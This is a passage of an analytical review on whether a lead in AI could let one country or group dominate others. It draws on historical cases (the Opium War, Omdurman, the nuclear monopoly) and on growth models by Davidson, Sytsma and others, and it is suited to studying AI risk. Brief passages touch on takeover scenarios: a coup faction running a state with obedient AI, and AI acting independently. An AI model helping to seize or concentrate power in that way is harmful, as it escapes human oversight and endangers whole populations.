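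| **Third:** the United States stays ahead of Japan | Japan's strength in electronics should have put it ahead | Computers spread faster and further in the American economy |

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025) review this evidence in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, and Ding replies. In the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of the British case, trade associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs, which helped factories and machinery spread quickly. Both theories predict British leadership, so the case can only help show which mechanism produced it.

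The second industrial revolution is a better test of the theories. Germany had outstanding chemists and a celebrated chemical industry, but American firms applied basic chemical processes in many other industries. The United States also widely used machine tools, which cut and shape metal precisely enough that parts are interchangeable without hand fitting. Machine tools were less glamorous than synthetic dyes, but almost every manufacturer of metal goods could use them.

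Japan is the most useful case because it had the supposed advantage and still did not overtake the United States. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* recounts how Japan excelled in semiconductors, computer hardware and consumer electronics in the 1980s. American firms had more software engineers and computer scientists to draw on, and used computers across more of the economy, including services. In the first two revolutions, countries with strong new industries may also have spread technology well, which would make the theories hard to tell apart. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen point out in their review that Japan had strong industries but did not spread technology widely.

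The political scientist David Kang thinks Japan failed for a simpler reason, that it had too few people. He also blames the country's decades of unwillingness to reform its economy, which grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. In the early 1990s its output per person peaked at around 85% of the American level and its total output reached 71%.

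Those two figures cannot come from the same measure. Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, so if each person produced 85% as much, Japan's total output would be only about 43% of America's. The higher figure probably reflects an unusually strong yen. By the lower figure, Kang is right that Japan was never close to becoming the larger economy. Japan also did not become more productive than America, though a small country can overtake a large one in productivity. The case therefore supports Ding's claim about productivity better than it would support a claim about national power.

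Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly. Ding's theory treats skilled people as the scarce input. If an AI system could adapt itself to each firm's work, it would in effect do the work of ordinary engineers. A country that had trained few engineers might then adopt AI almost as fast as one that had trained many, and national differences would depend more on access to the systems and firms' willingness to reorganise.

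### Conquest in the industrial era

Ding compares great powers with one another. The technological gap between industrial states and the countries they colonised was much wider, and it is the best historical support for the fear that a technological lead lets one state subjugate others.

Britain fought China in the First Opium War, from 1839 to 1842, over confiscated opium and restrictions on foreign trade at Canton. A report to the British government, cited in MIT Visualizing Cultures' *Hostilities*, listed 69 British dead and 451 wounded in combat and estimated Chinese casualties at 18,000 to 20,000, or about 35 to 38 for every British casualty. The British fleet that arrived in June 1840 carried only about 4,000 fighting men, and reinforcements later brought the total to around 12,000.

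The iron steamship *Nemesis* shows what the new technology added. Fully loaded, it needed only six feet of water, so it could enter shallow rivers and close in on Chinese war junks. It could also move against the wind and tow large sailing warships within range of coastal forts. At the Second Battle of Chuanbi in January 1841, the *Nemesis* helped British forces capture two forts in an hour. An estimated 500 or more Chinese died, and 38 British were wounded.

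In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Yangzi River meets the Grand Canal. The emperor feared losing control of southern China and agreed to negotiate, even though China's total output was still larger than Britain's. The Treaty of Nanjing opened five ports, gave Britain Hong Kong and required China to pay for both the opium and the war. The emperor still ruled nearly all of China, so Britain had coerced the country rather than conquered it. Other Western powers then obtained similar "unequal treaties", and the system lasted for about a century.

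By the end of the century the gap in weapons was wide enough for quick conquests. On September 2, 1898, a British-led army under Herbert Kitchener fought at Omdurman against the Mahdist state, which ruled most of Sudan. According to EBSCO's *Battle of Omdurman*, 10,000 Mahdists and 48 of Kitchener's soldiers died. Even Egyptian troops with obsolete rifles could stop an attack at 500 yards, far beyond the effective range of the best-armed Mahdists. The battle effectively ended Mahdist power, according to the National Army Museum's *The Battle of Omdurman*. Britain and Egypt took over the country.

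### What else the conquerors had

Better weapons were only part of the explanation. In the Americas, diseases from Europe killed so many people that the Spanish conquests are poor evidence of what technology alone could do. In the Opium War, however, disease mostly weakened the British, who had the better weapons. Between July and December 1840, British hospitals recorded 448 deaths, more than six times the number of British soldiers and sailors killed in combat during the whole war. At one point, only 50 of the 560 men in an Indian regiment were fit for duty. Britain still won, which makes the war stronger evidence that its weapons and ships mattered.

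Britain used local and colonial troops to field larger armies than it could easily have sent from home. British Battles' *Battle of Omdurman* lists 8,200 British and 17,600 Egyptian and Sudanese soldiers in Kitchener's army, so about two-thirds of the men who defeated the Mahdists came from the region. The Mahdist army probably had around 50,000 men. In China, Indian recruits made up a large part of the British force, and British commanders also hired Chinese labourers. An industrial state could arm other people to fight for it, but only if it could also pay, command and supply them.

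Money also mattered. The East India Company, which governed much of India and profited from opium, owned the *Nemesis* and operated nearly all the other iron steamers that joined it. Britain also recovered much of its spending by making China pay. A state with the same ships but no base in India would have found it much harder to fight a three-year war on the Chinese coast.

China's own government made the gap worse. Lin Zexu, the commissioner at Canton, reported early defeats as victories, and the emperor did not grasp how serious the threat was until British ships approached Beijing in August 1840. The New York Review of Books describes thirty years of civil wars, beginning around 1850, that may have killed as many as fifty million people. A state fighting for survival at home had less chance to build a modern army and navy, which helps explain why the unequal treaties lasted so long.

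These factors do not replace the technological explanation. Britain had money and Indian troops long before 1840, but without its advantage in ships and guns, a few thousand men could hardly have threatened an empire of several hundred million people. The conquests show that a large technological lead can greatly reduce the number of soldiers a state needs to coerce another, if it also has the organisation to use that lead.

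### The American nuclear monopoly

Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* dates the first American nuclear test to July 16, 1945, and the first Soviet test to August 29, 1949. Between those tests, only the United States had nuclear weapons, the most powerful weapons on Earth. Yet the Soviet Union kept control of Eastern Europe throughout this monopoly, and in June 1948 it cut off the land routes to the Western-occupied parts of Berlin.

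The American arsenal was much weaker than this ratio suggests. *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the two countries' military balance and the Berlin crisis, gives the number of warheads:

| Year | American nuclear warheads |
|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 |
| 1946 | 9 |
| 1947 | 13 |
| 1948 | 50 |
| 1949 | 170 |

According to an estimate in *The Sandia Pioneers* (American Diplomacy, 2002), defeating the Soviet Union would have taken about 400 atomic bombs. The United States had fewer than half that many when its nuclear monopoly ended.

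The United States also had trouble using the bombs it had. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 aircraft could deliver them, and those aircraft needed bases near the Soviet Union. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one weapon. When General Curtis LeMay took over the bomber force in late 1948, he ordered a simulated attack in which no crew hit its target. Half of the 303 bombing runs missed by more than 10,100 feet, too far for a Hiroshima-type bomb to be effective. The early atomic force illustrates a point the historian Victor Seow stresses in his review of Ding's book, that technology gives a state power only if people maintain it and know how to use it.

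The Soviet Union could do great damage without a nuclear weapon. It had about 175 divisions and could expand to 320 within a month of mobilising, while the Western powers could muster perhaps ten to meet an attack. According to a policy document that President Truman approved in November 1948, Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months. American planners expected to retreat, bomb Soviet industry for a long time and then raise a large army to retake what they had lost. They did not think atomic bombing alone would win the war.

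The American government was also not trying to take over the world. For a time, Truman hoped an international body would control nuclear weapons. He kept them out of military hands in peacetime and said he prayed he would never have to order their use again. A more aggressive government might have built bombs faster or made open threats, so the period does not show the most a nuclear monopoly could have achieved.

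The monopoly may still have made Soviet leaders more cautious. They withdrew their troops from Iran in 1946, did not press their demands for control of the Turkish Straits and gave up on an occupation zone in Japan. During the Berlin blockade they left the air routes open and did not jam Western radar, although jamming would have done much to defeat the airlift that supplied the city. They ended the blockade in 1949 without having stopped the creation of a West German state. *The Soviet Union versus the United States* attributes part of this restraint to fear of the bomb, but acknowledges that there is little direct evidence that Soviet leaders weighed a nuclear response when they made decisions about Berlin. The Soviet Union had also just lost tens of millions of people in the Second World War, which gave it another reason to avoid a war.

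Fear of the bomb also hastened the end of the monopoly. Soviet spies had collected information on the American programme during the war, and Stalin ordered a crash effort as soon as the fighting stopped. "Build the bomb—it will remove the great danger from us," he told his scientists. One of the hardest questions for any follower was whether such a weapon could work at all. The United States could not demonstrate its lead without answering that question, as it did at Hiroshima.

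### When a lead became coercive

These cases suggest that the size of a lead depends on how much each side can hurt the other by any means. China in 1840 could not attack Britain and had no practical way to seize anything that Britain would have ended the war to recover. When only the United States had the atomic bomb, the Soviet Union could still have occupied Western Europe. Counting only the most advanced weapons would have made the American lead look larger than the British one, but Britain had far more freedom to use its advantage.

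The lead also has to last longer than the leader needs to turn it into usable force. Britain could send the *Nemesis* to China within about a year of building it, and China did not begin to build modern arsenals until about twenty years later. The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, and the arsenal was still well short of the 400-bomb estimate when it ended. The number of warheads more than tripled in the last year, so the monopoly became militarily useful just as it was running out. American officials did not know how long it would last, and guesses about when other countries would get the bomb shaped their policy.

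How long a lead lasts depends largely on whether rivals can copy or buy the technology. Western powers imposed unequal treaties on Japan in the 1850s, but Japan adopted Western industry and weapons so quickly that it defeated China in 1895. Ethiopia bought modern rifles and artillery from abroad and used them to defeat an Italian army at Adwa in 1896, two years before Omdurman. Neither country had to invent its weapons, but both needed a government that could raise the money and organise an army around them, which the Qing government struggled to do during its civil wars.

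Ding's account can be consistent with the history of conquest because the great powers he studies could all adopt the main technologies of their time, while the countries that industrial states coerced had received new technology slowly or not at all. Among the great powers, the leader gained a higher income than its rivals but no lasting ability to overpower them. Britain could force terms on China, but its industrial methods soon spread to Germany and the United States, which later overtook it. The most dangerous technology would be one that spread widely inside one country but barely crossed its borders, because the leader would gain both wealth and a military advantage that others could not close.

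### How much a few cases can support

Ding's theory covers only three industrial revolutions, and he knew the outcome of each before he wrote it. Drezner objects that the theory is useful mainly in hindsight, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which inventions will become general-purpose technologies. Ding answers that researchers have begun to measure this early, for example by counting how many patent classes mention a technology. Such a count can show that a technology is spreading, but not which country will benefit most.

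Wei and Solingen raise a similar problem about skills. Ding does not specify in advance what makes a training system effective, so he may be calling a system effective because its country succeeded. He concedes that the right form of training has varied from one revolution to the next. He also statistically compares software engineering training and the spread of computers across a broader set of countries. That comparison can test whether skills help a technology to spread, but it provides little evidence about whether that spread leads to power, because most of those countries were never candidates for world leadership. Wei and Solingen note that the best adopters do not always become dominant powers, and ask whether wars and political ambition sometimes cause technology to spread.

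The evidence about conquest has a different bias, toward one-sided victories. Omdurman and the Opium War are famous partly because they were so one-sided, and a list of such victories leaves out the campaigns that better-armed states lost or never attempted. Estimating how often a lead in weapons brings victory requires all the cases with a given gap in weapons, including defeats such as Italy's at Adwa. Only the United States has held a nuclear monopoly, and its aims were limited, so that case cannot show what a different government would have done.

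No leader has dominated every rival, but this is also weaker evidence than it sounds. Britain's lead in the first industrial revolution, America's leads in the second and third, and the nuclear monopoly make only four major leads. If each had independently carried a 20% chance of world domination, there would still have been about a 41% chance that none led to it. The record therefore counts against the idea that a technological lead usually brings domination, but it cannot rule out a one-in-five chance for the next one.

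## Economic models of one country pulling ahead

Britain lost its economic lead after its industrial methods spread to Germany and the United States. Economic models can show what would have to be different for a country that leads in AI to keep pulling ahead. In most of them, this depends on whether AI makes growth accelerate and how soon other countries can use the same AI.

### How accelerating growth widens a lead

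In 2025 Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world. It might then gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone. Davidson describes his argument as speculative.

Output has grown roughly exponentially in recent history, doubling about every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same percentage rate, their shares of combined output stay the same. An economy of 60 and an economy of 40 that both grow by 3% a year will still produce 60% and 40% of their combined output a century from now.

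AI could change this by turning labour into something a country can build. A rich country can already pay for more factories, but it can't quickly produce more workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce still more output. Growth would then become superexponential, meaning the percentage growth rate would keep rising. Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much.

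He illustrates the idea with the formula *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting size, *t* is the number of years and *k* is a constant. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is *k* times its current size, so larger economies grow faster. If *k* is 0.0005, an economy of 60 starts out growing at 3% a year and an economy of 40 at 2%.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
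|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 86 | 50 | 63% |
| 20 | 150 | 67 | 69% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

The larger economy gains only three percentage points in the first decade, so anyone reading the early statistics would have little warning of what was coming. It also reaches infinite size a few months after year 33, so the formula can describe only part of any real path.

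Both economies follow the same growth curve, with the smaller one about 17 years behind. When output doubles every 30 years, a 17-year delay leaves the follower about a third smaller. If output doubled every two years, the same delay would leave the leader about 300 times as large as the follower.

### Trade, suppliers and copying

In the formula, each economy grows alone, but countries that trade also share markets, parts and inventions. Davidson therefore thinks the size of the trading bloc matters more than the size of any one country. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If it stopped trading while other countries kept trading with one another, its share would fall to 10% after 20 years, according to the formula. To outgrow the rest, a country or bloc would need to start with more than half of world output.

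Davidson thinks an AI lead could take the United States past that point. If American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, as Britain's roughly did, the country would produce about 73% of the world total. The same increase would give China about 67%. But Britain rose from only 1% of world output to 8%, and this took from 1500 to 1900. A country that already produces a quarter of the total has much less room to increase its share.

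An alliance could reach half of world output without any such rise. Davidson roughly estimates that the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce 50.5%, so losing almost any member would put the alliance below half.

No country makes everything it needs to grow. The clearest example is advanced chips, which depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML and on specialised suppliers in many other places. Davidson replies that even if a sudden end to trade cut every country's output to a third, a country with more than half of world output would still have more than half. It could threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or gradually replace its foreign suppliers. And if its output doubled every year, it would soon recover its losses. But Davidson assumes that the break would hurt both sides equally. A leader whose growth came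 from AI might suffer more than its suppliers if it lost access to chip-making machines.

Davidson finds copying the hardest objection to answer. Followers can imitate the leader's discoveries instead of making their own, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for long periods. Sometimes they need only a hint. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph showing that the model's answers improved when it used more computing power to think, which made similar systems much easier for others to build. Competitors can also train their models on the outputs of any AI that a company sells, and engineers can take apart a robot to copy it.

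If the United States led in AI, its own companies would help the technology spread. AI can supply the mental work for manufacturing, but most of the world's factories, raw materials and manual workers are outside the United States. American companies would therefore profit from selling AI to foreign manufacturers. German manufacturers, for example, could use it to design and build better robots. Those robots would be in Germany, as would the next generation they helped to build. If several American companies competed for the business, German firms might keep most of the gains. To stop the technology from spreading this way, the American government would have to block sales that made the United States richer.

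A bloc that outgrows everyone else also sets a precedent for its own members to split. Suppose 100 people each control 1% of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49. Nothing then stops 26 of the 51 from doing the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this may refuse to join. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could overcome their fear, and that within a single country the government could stop a faction from breaking away. Neither candidate is therefore ideal, because an alliance is large enough but lacks a common government, and the United States produces only a quarter of world output.

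Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely way this could happen is for the United States and its allies to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their existing controls on AI chips. A small group that seized power in a coup might also attempt it, using obedient AI to run the government and economy.

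Even then, the lead might not last, because technology may eventually reach its physical limits. The leader would then stop growing, and the others could catch up. Davidson suggests that the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it was still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would have an advantage that others could not remove by copying its technology. But if countries claimed these resources in proportion to their economies, each country's share would stay the same.

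### Whether automated laboratories would leak less

Critics of Davidson's essay argue that copying would become much less effective once AI did the leader's research. Rivals can now learn secrets by recruiting spies or hiring engineers, but an automated laboratory might have no human staff who understood its secrets. A company could also more easily stop its AI systems from talking to outsiders than silence thousands of employees.

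Copying might also be too slow. Suppose the leader's technology advances 100 times as fast as usual, and foreign engineers need six months to take apart a product and learn to make it. By the time they finish, the leader will have made another 50 years' worth of ordinary progress. If AI made the engineers ten times as fast, their copy would still be about five years' worth of ordinary progress behind.

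Davidson replies that products and publications probably spread more technology than spies do, and that the leader's companies would still want to sell abroad. He also sees no reason why AI should speed up invention more than imitation, since an imitator starts with extra clues. This argument assumes that the followers' AI is about as good as the leader's. If it is six months behind while AI is improving very rapidly, he accepts that the followers might copy too slowly to catch up. They would have another chance if software progress slowed while factories were still expanding.

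The disagreement is therefore mostly about how long the leader can keep the best AI to itself. The argument about leaks applies mainly to research secrets. It is weaker if the leader sells its best AI to foreign customers, because those customers could use it to copy the leader's other products.

A single company could refuse such sales more easily than a country could stop all its companies from making them. Davidson imagines a company that has the best AI to itself for nine months and starts with $1 trillion worth of machines. If the machines could build enough new ones to double their total value every month, they would be worth $512 trillion at the end, compared with about $400 trillion for all the productive equipment and buildings in the rest of the world. The company would end up with only about $1.7 trillion if the value doubled once a year, the rate Davidson originally expected soon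 after human-level AI. He later decided that faster doubling was more plausible, because AI software might improve a lot before the company had to build most of the machines. He still thinks it unlikely that a company would outgrow the world.

### Decisive economic advantage

Davidson treats copying as an obstacle that the leader must overcome through policy. Sytsma's (2026) RAND report, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, models copying as a force that works directly against those that widen a lead.

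A country has a decisive economic advantage once those forces will keep widening its lead no matter what the follower realistically does, even if the leader is still only slightly richer. The term does not imply that the leader can force others to obey. Sytsma leaves open whether economic dominance would bring political or military dominance, and assumes throughout that people stay in control of their AI.

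The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks three gaps between them:

- **Technology:** how much more productive the leader's technology is.
- **Deployment:** how much more widely the leader uses AI in its economy.
- **Hardware:** how much more capacity the leader has to run AI, including chips, data centres and electricity.

The leader begins with a temporary advantage in all of these. After that advantage fades, and as long as there is enough hardware, two equations describe what happens:

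- Yearly change in the technology gap = λ*x* × technology gap + β × deployment gap
- Yearly change in the deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λ*z* × deployment gap

The numbers λ*x* and λ*z* are usually negative, because imitation closes the gaps. If λ*x* is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves about every five years. The other two numbers favour the leader. β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how much more it uses AI as its technology improves.

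Suppose the technology gap is 1. The deployment gap then grows until it levels off at ρ/|λ*z*|. Learning from this extra deployment adds βρ/|λ*z*| to the technology gap each year, while copying removes |λ*x*|. The lead grows if learning adds more than copying removes, which is the condition βρ > λ*x*λ*z*.

Sytsma works through several imagined futures, of which these two show the condition most clearly:

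| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| λ*x* and λ*z* | −0.25 each | −0.20 each |
| β | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| ρ | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Learning feedback, βρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Damping, λ*x*λ*z* | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| Result | The gaps close | The gaps widen |

In the scaling-wall case, copying is over 12 times as strong as the learning feedback, and even the slowest-fading part of the lead halves about every four years. In the flywheel case, the feedback is about 20 times as strong as the damping, even though followers copy quickly and AI does not speed up its own improvement.

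With unlimited hardware, the flywheel would double the gaps every year. In practice the leader would soon run short of chips and electricity, and could then expand its use of AI only as fast as it built more capacity. The gaps would still keep growing if the leader spent enough of its higher income on hardware. With the values Sytsma uses for this case, they would double about every four and a half years.

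These gaps are logarithms, so doubling a gap squares the ratio between the two economies. In the model, a leader twice as rich as its rival would become four times as rich after one doubling and sixteen times as rich after two. Sytsma notes that the lead could settle at a very large but finite size, rather than growing without limit, if copying became easier as the gap widened, as it well might.

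### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and looked at the result after 20 years. The leader's initial advantage lasted between 3 and 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity.

In about 20% of the simulations, the economies were converging. In many others the leader became at least 100 times as rich as the follower, and this happened more often when the initial advantage lasted longer:

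| Length of initial advantage | Hundredfold gap, slow investment | Hundredfold gap, fast investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 39% | 46% |
| 6 months | 45% | 53% |
| 12 months | 46% | 57% |
| 24 months | 58% | 62% |

For one of two equal economies to become a hundred times larger than the other in 20 years, it would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster every year. If the leader then spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would be spending ten times the follower's entire output.

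In the remaining simulations, the leader also pulled ahead, but slowly, and was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. The label "decisive economic advantage" therefore covers both overwhelming dominance and leads that people at the time might hardly notice.

AI progress was self-reinforcing in 96% of the cases that reached a hundredfold gap. In the model, this means that λ*x* is positive, so a technology lead grows even without wider deployment. These cases took about ten years on average to reach that gap. Of the 82 cases without self-reinforcing progress, 80 depended on the leader reinvesting its income in hardware.

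Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower resisted once the leader was five times as rich. A policy of "full-stack denial" would restrict the leader's chips, supplies and opportunities to learn. In its strongest form, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 11.5% of cases with it. A milder policy, which used technical standards and purchasing rules to limit where the leader could sell its AI, prevented the gap in 19.3% of cases without self-reinforcing progress and 0.8% with it. Strong denial worked better if it began while the lead was still small, preventing about 25% of hundredfold gaps with self-reinforcing progress.

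The contrast between 92.8% and 11.5% depends a lot on how Sytsma represents the policy. Strong denial lowers λ*x* by 0.06, which can't make it negative if it started at, say, 0.3. The 92.8% figure also comes from only about 80 simulations. And the follower may not be able to carry out the policy. To deny chips to a country five times as rich, it would have to control a part of the supply chain that the richer country could not replace.

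### Why these shares are not probabilities

The shares of 39% to 62% depend on which values Sytsma allowed and how often each came up, so they are not the chance that one country becomes a hundred times as rich as another.

For λ*x*, every value from −0.30 to 0.50 was equally likely. Positive values make up five-eighths of that range, so about 62% of the simulations had self-reinforcing progress built in from the start. That share comes from the choice of range and isn't evidence that such progress is 62% likely. Sytsma based the lower limit on research into how quickly knowledge loses its commercial value, and the upper limit on estimates of how much automated research could speed up progress in AI software. For the upper limit, Sytsma also guessed that half of software progress would matter for the wider economy and that a quarter of the extra speed would remain despite copying.

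This choice has a large effect. About 78% of the simulations with self-reinforcing progress reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of those without it. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a 10% chance and accepted the rest of the model should therefore expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time.

A positive λ*x* also requires more than recursive self-improvement. AI could greatly speed up AI research in both countries, or in one country whose discoveries the other soon copied, and the gap would still close. The evidence that AI is already accelerating work at Anthropic is therefore little help in estimating λ*x*.

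The ranges for learning also favour divergence. Sytsma had no historical evidence for β or ρ and let each take any value from 0 to 1. The strongest damping the ranges allow is 0.30 × 0.36, or 0.108. The product of two random numbers between 0 and 1 exceeds that about 65% of the time. If hardware were unlimited, the learning feedback would therefore usually outweigh even the fastest copying in the model.

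The simulations are more useful for showing which assumptions matter. In the model, a long head start makes an extreme gap more likely but is not enough to cause one, and slow investment mostly delays divergence rather than preventing it. The model has no third countries and no explicit trade in goods, so it can't show whether the rest of the world would join the leader, supply the follower or form a larger bloc. Most of the difficulties with Davidson's argument concern these possibilities.

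### Whether AI can do every job

Davidson and Sytsma both assume that AI could eventually replace human labour completely. In Sytsma's model, an economy's labour is the number of people plus the number of AI workers, with each AI worker counted as between 1 and 16 people. The figure of 16 assumes that an AI could work about four times as many hours as a person and be four times as efficient. Because AI can do any job, the next million AI workers are as useful as the last million, and a shortage of people never holds the economy back.

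The economist Daron Acemoglu assumes a much smaller role for AI. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) calculates the gain in output as roughly the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, reports that Acemoglu now expects AI to profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term and to raise productivity by about 0.55% over ten years. These figures imply an average saving of about 11% on the affected tasks.

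An advantage that small could not let one country outgrow the world. But Acemoglu's low figure depends on AI handling few tasks, and it may already be too low. American workers reported in mid-2026 that generative AI was saving them 2.2% of their working hours. If they used even half of that time productively, the gain would probably exceed what he expects over a decade. Acemoglu told Lichtenberg that huge gains from automation would require something close to human-level AI, which he doubts is near. His disagreement with Davidson is therefore largely about what AI will be able to do.

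A different objection applies even if AI becomes extremely good at most tasks. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, treat the tasks in an economy as links in a chain, so that output depends most on the weakest ones. An unlimited supply of one thing would then raise total output only by about that thing's share of the economy. Software makes up about 2% of American output, so infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. People would still need houses, meals and medical care, and they would still have to decide what the software should do.

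Jones and Tonetti find that automation was nevertheless important in the past. Machines have improved at least three percentage points a year faster than workers at the tasks each does, so the economy gains whenever a task passes from people to machines. If American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, they would have lost 87% of their productivity growth up to 2023. Better machines for the tasks already automated would have made little difference, because the tasks still done by people would have limited output.

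They then project this process forwards. Growth speeds up in every projection because automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, output in the model becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, and only once machines have taken over the last weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, likewise argues that growth will not accelerate much until AI has automated the vast majority of weak links.

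Slow acceleration would greatly reduce the advantage of being ahead. Suppose a leader with 60% of two countries' combined output grows at 2.5% a year while its rival grows at 2%. After 50 years the leader would have about 66%, compared with 86% after 30 years in Davidson's formula. The rival would also have decades to copy the leader.

Jones and Tonetti's projections have their own weaknesses. They call their method of measuring past automation "heroic", because they asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks machines had taken over each year, and they warn that their numbers may change. The past may also be a poor guide to the speed of AI. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly on the grounds that automation will happen earlier than Jones allows. AI has recently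 improved faster than most forecasters expected, which supports this criticism for mental work, but less so for construction, nursing and other physical tasks, where the remaining bottlenecks are likely to be.

Sytsma concludes that a decisive economic advantage would still be possible if AI could not fully replace people. In that version of the model, extra AI adds less to output while people still do much of the work, but this limit disappears as AI becomes dominant. This result holds only if people and AI are fairly easy to substitute for each other. If more of one is of little use without the other, the same equation implies that each additional AI worker adds less and less. Sytsma's check therefore leaves the bottleneck objection largely unanswered.

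Bottlenecks would also affect who got the gains. If AI made mental work cheap, the things that remained scarce would become more valuable, and many of them would be outside the leading country. A state with rare minerals, skilled manual workers or a company like ASML could charge more for what it supplied. The leader could do without these suppliers only if it had automated nearly all physical production at home, which requires much more than having the best AI model.

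### Poorer countries that adopt AI later

Countries could fall far behind even if nobody tried to stop AI from spreading. Income per person in Britain was about five times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today. Industrial technology eventually reached most of the world, but it reached some places so late that the gap grew. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, applies this pattern to AI. Its author makes grants to speed up growth in poorer countries.

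In the model, the economy grows faster as machines take over a larger share of tasks. That share follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as only the hardest tasks remain. In the main scenario, rich countries take 15 years to automate fully, and their economies end up growing by about 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

The delay comes mostly from costs. Suppose a robot that replaces one worker costs $50,000 a year to run. An employer in Seattle who pays the worker $65,000 would save $15,000 a year by using the robot. An employer in Lilongwe, Malawi, who pays $2,000 would lose $48,000. Poorer countries also pay higher interest rates and often lack reliable electricity or factories that new machines would fit into.

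The robots become worthwhile in poorer countries once they are cheap enough. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in one country as in another, their price has to halve a little over three times to make up the difference. If the price halves every three years, that takes about ten years.

After 25 years, average income in the poorer countries is about a fifth of what it would have been if they had adopted AI immediately. This is roughly what one would expect from ten years of growth at 2% instead of 18%, which would leave income at a little under a quarter of its potential level. The calculation covers 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China. Coefficient Giving values each year of faster adoption at $42.6 trillion in today's money, more than a third of current annual world output.

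As in Davidson's formula, this gap grows because a fixed delay matters more when the leader is growing faster. But it doesn't require the leader to block exports, and it doesn't give any single country control. China is an early adopter in this model, so the United States could move far ahead of Malawi without gaining any ground on its main rival.

How the gap between countries then changes depends on whether growth continues to accelerate. If growth stays high everywhere but stops rising, the poorer countries remain about five times worse off relative to the leaders than they would have been. If the boost from AI is temporary, they catch up as the leaders slow down. If growth keeps accelerating without limit, the gap keeps widening, and the leaders may be able to set the rules for everyone else. Poorer countries could also start growing faster than the leaders, but Coefficient Giving thinks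 this would require growth to come mainly from ideas they could copy for free, whereas in its model the gains depend on expensive machines.

The assumption that poorer countries will eventually complete the same transition may be too optimistic. Many countries have still not fully adopted electricity or computers, and war or weak institutions could leave some permanently less automated. But AI could shorten the delay, for example by giving a chemical plant in Nigeria the engineering advice it now lacks.

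The model depends most on the assumption that robots will soon do most physical work, including cooking and construction. Coefficient Giving concedes that its conclusion matters much less if they do not. If AI automated only mental work, growth in rich countries would level off sooner, and poorer countries, with their many young workers, could specialise in making physical goods for export.

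## Whether an AI lead could overcome military deterrence

A country that AI made far richer than its rivals might still be unable to dictate to those with nuclear weapons. The United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times North Korea's economic power, yet they have had little success forcing its government to do anything it strongly opposes. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gave this example when 80,000 Hours interviewed him and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, about their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* essay on AI and nuclear deterrence.

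North Korea's protection comes from its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb an attack and still retaliate with nuclear weapons. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon compares conflict without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the result. He likens conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weak country that cares enough can outbid a strong one.

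Holders of the dominance doctrine expect AI to remove this protection by letting the leader disarm its rivals cheaply. Amadori and colleagues cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* for this claim. Some who share this expectation hope that an alliance of democracies would use such a lead only for diplomatic pressure. That pressure would work largely because other states knew the alliance could disarm them.

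*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025), RAND testimony to a United States Senate subcommittee, lists a sudden military advantage from "wonder weapons" as the first of five problems. The others are a shift in the balance of power, non-experts who can build dangerous weapons, AI that acts independently, and instability during the race. Mitre's example of a wonder weapon is a cyberattack so effective that the victim cannot strike back in cyberspace. This is narrower than Aschenbrenner's claim because it would leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place.

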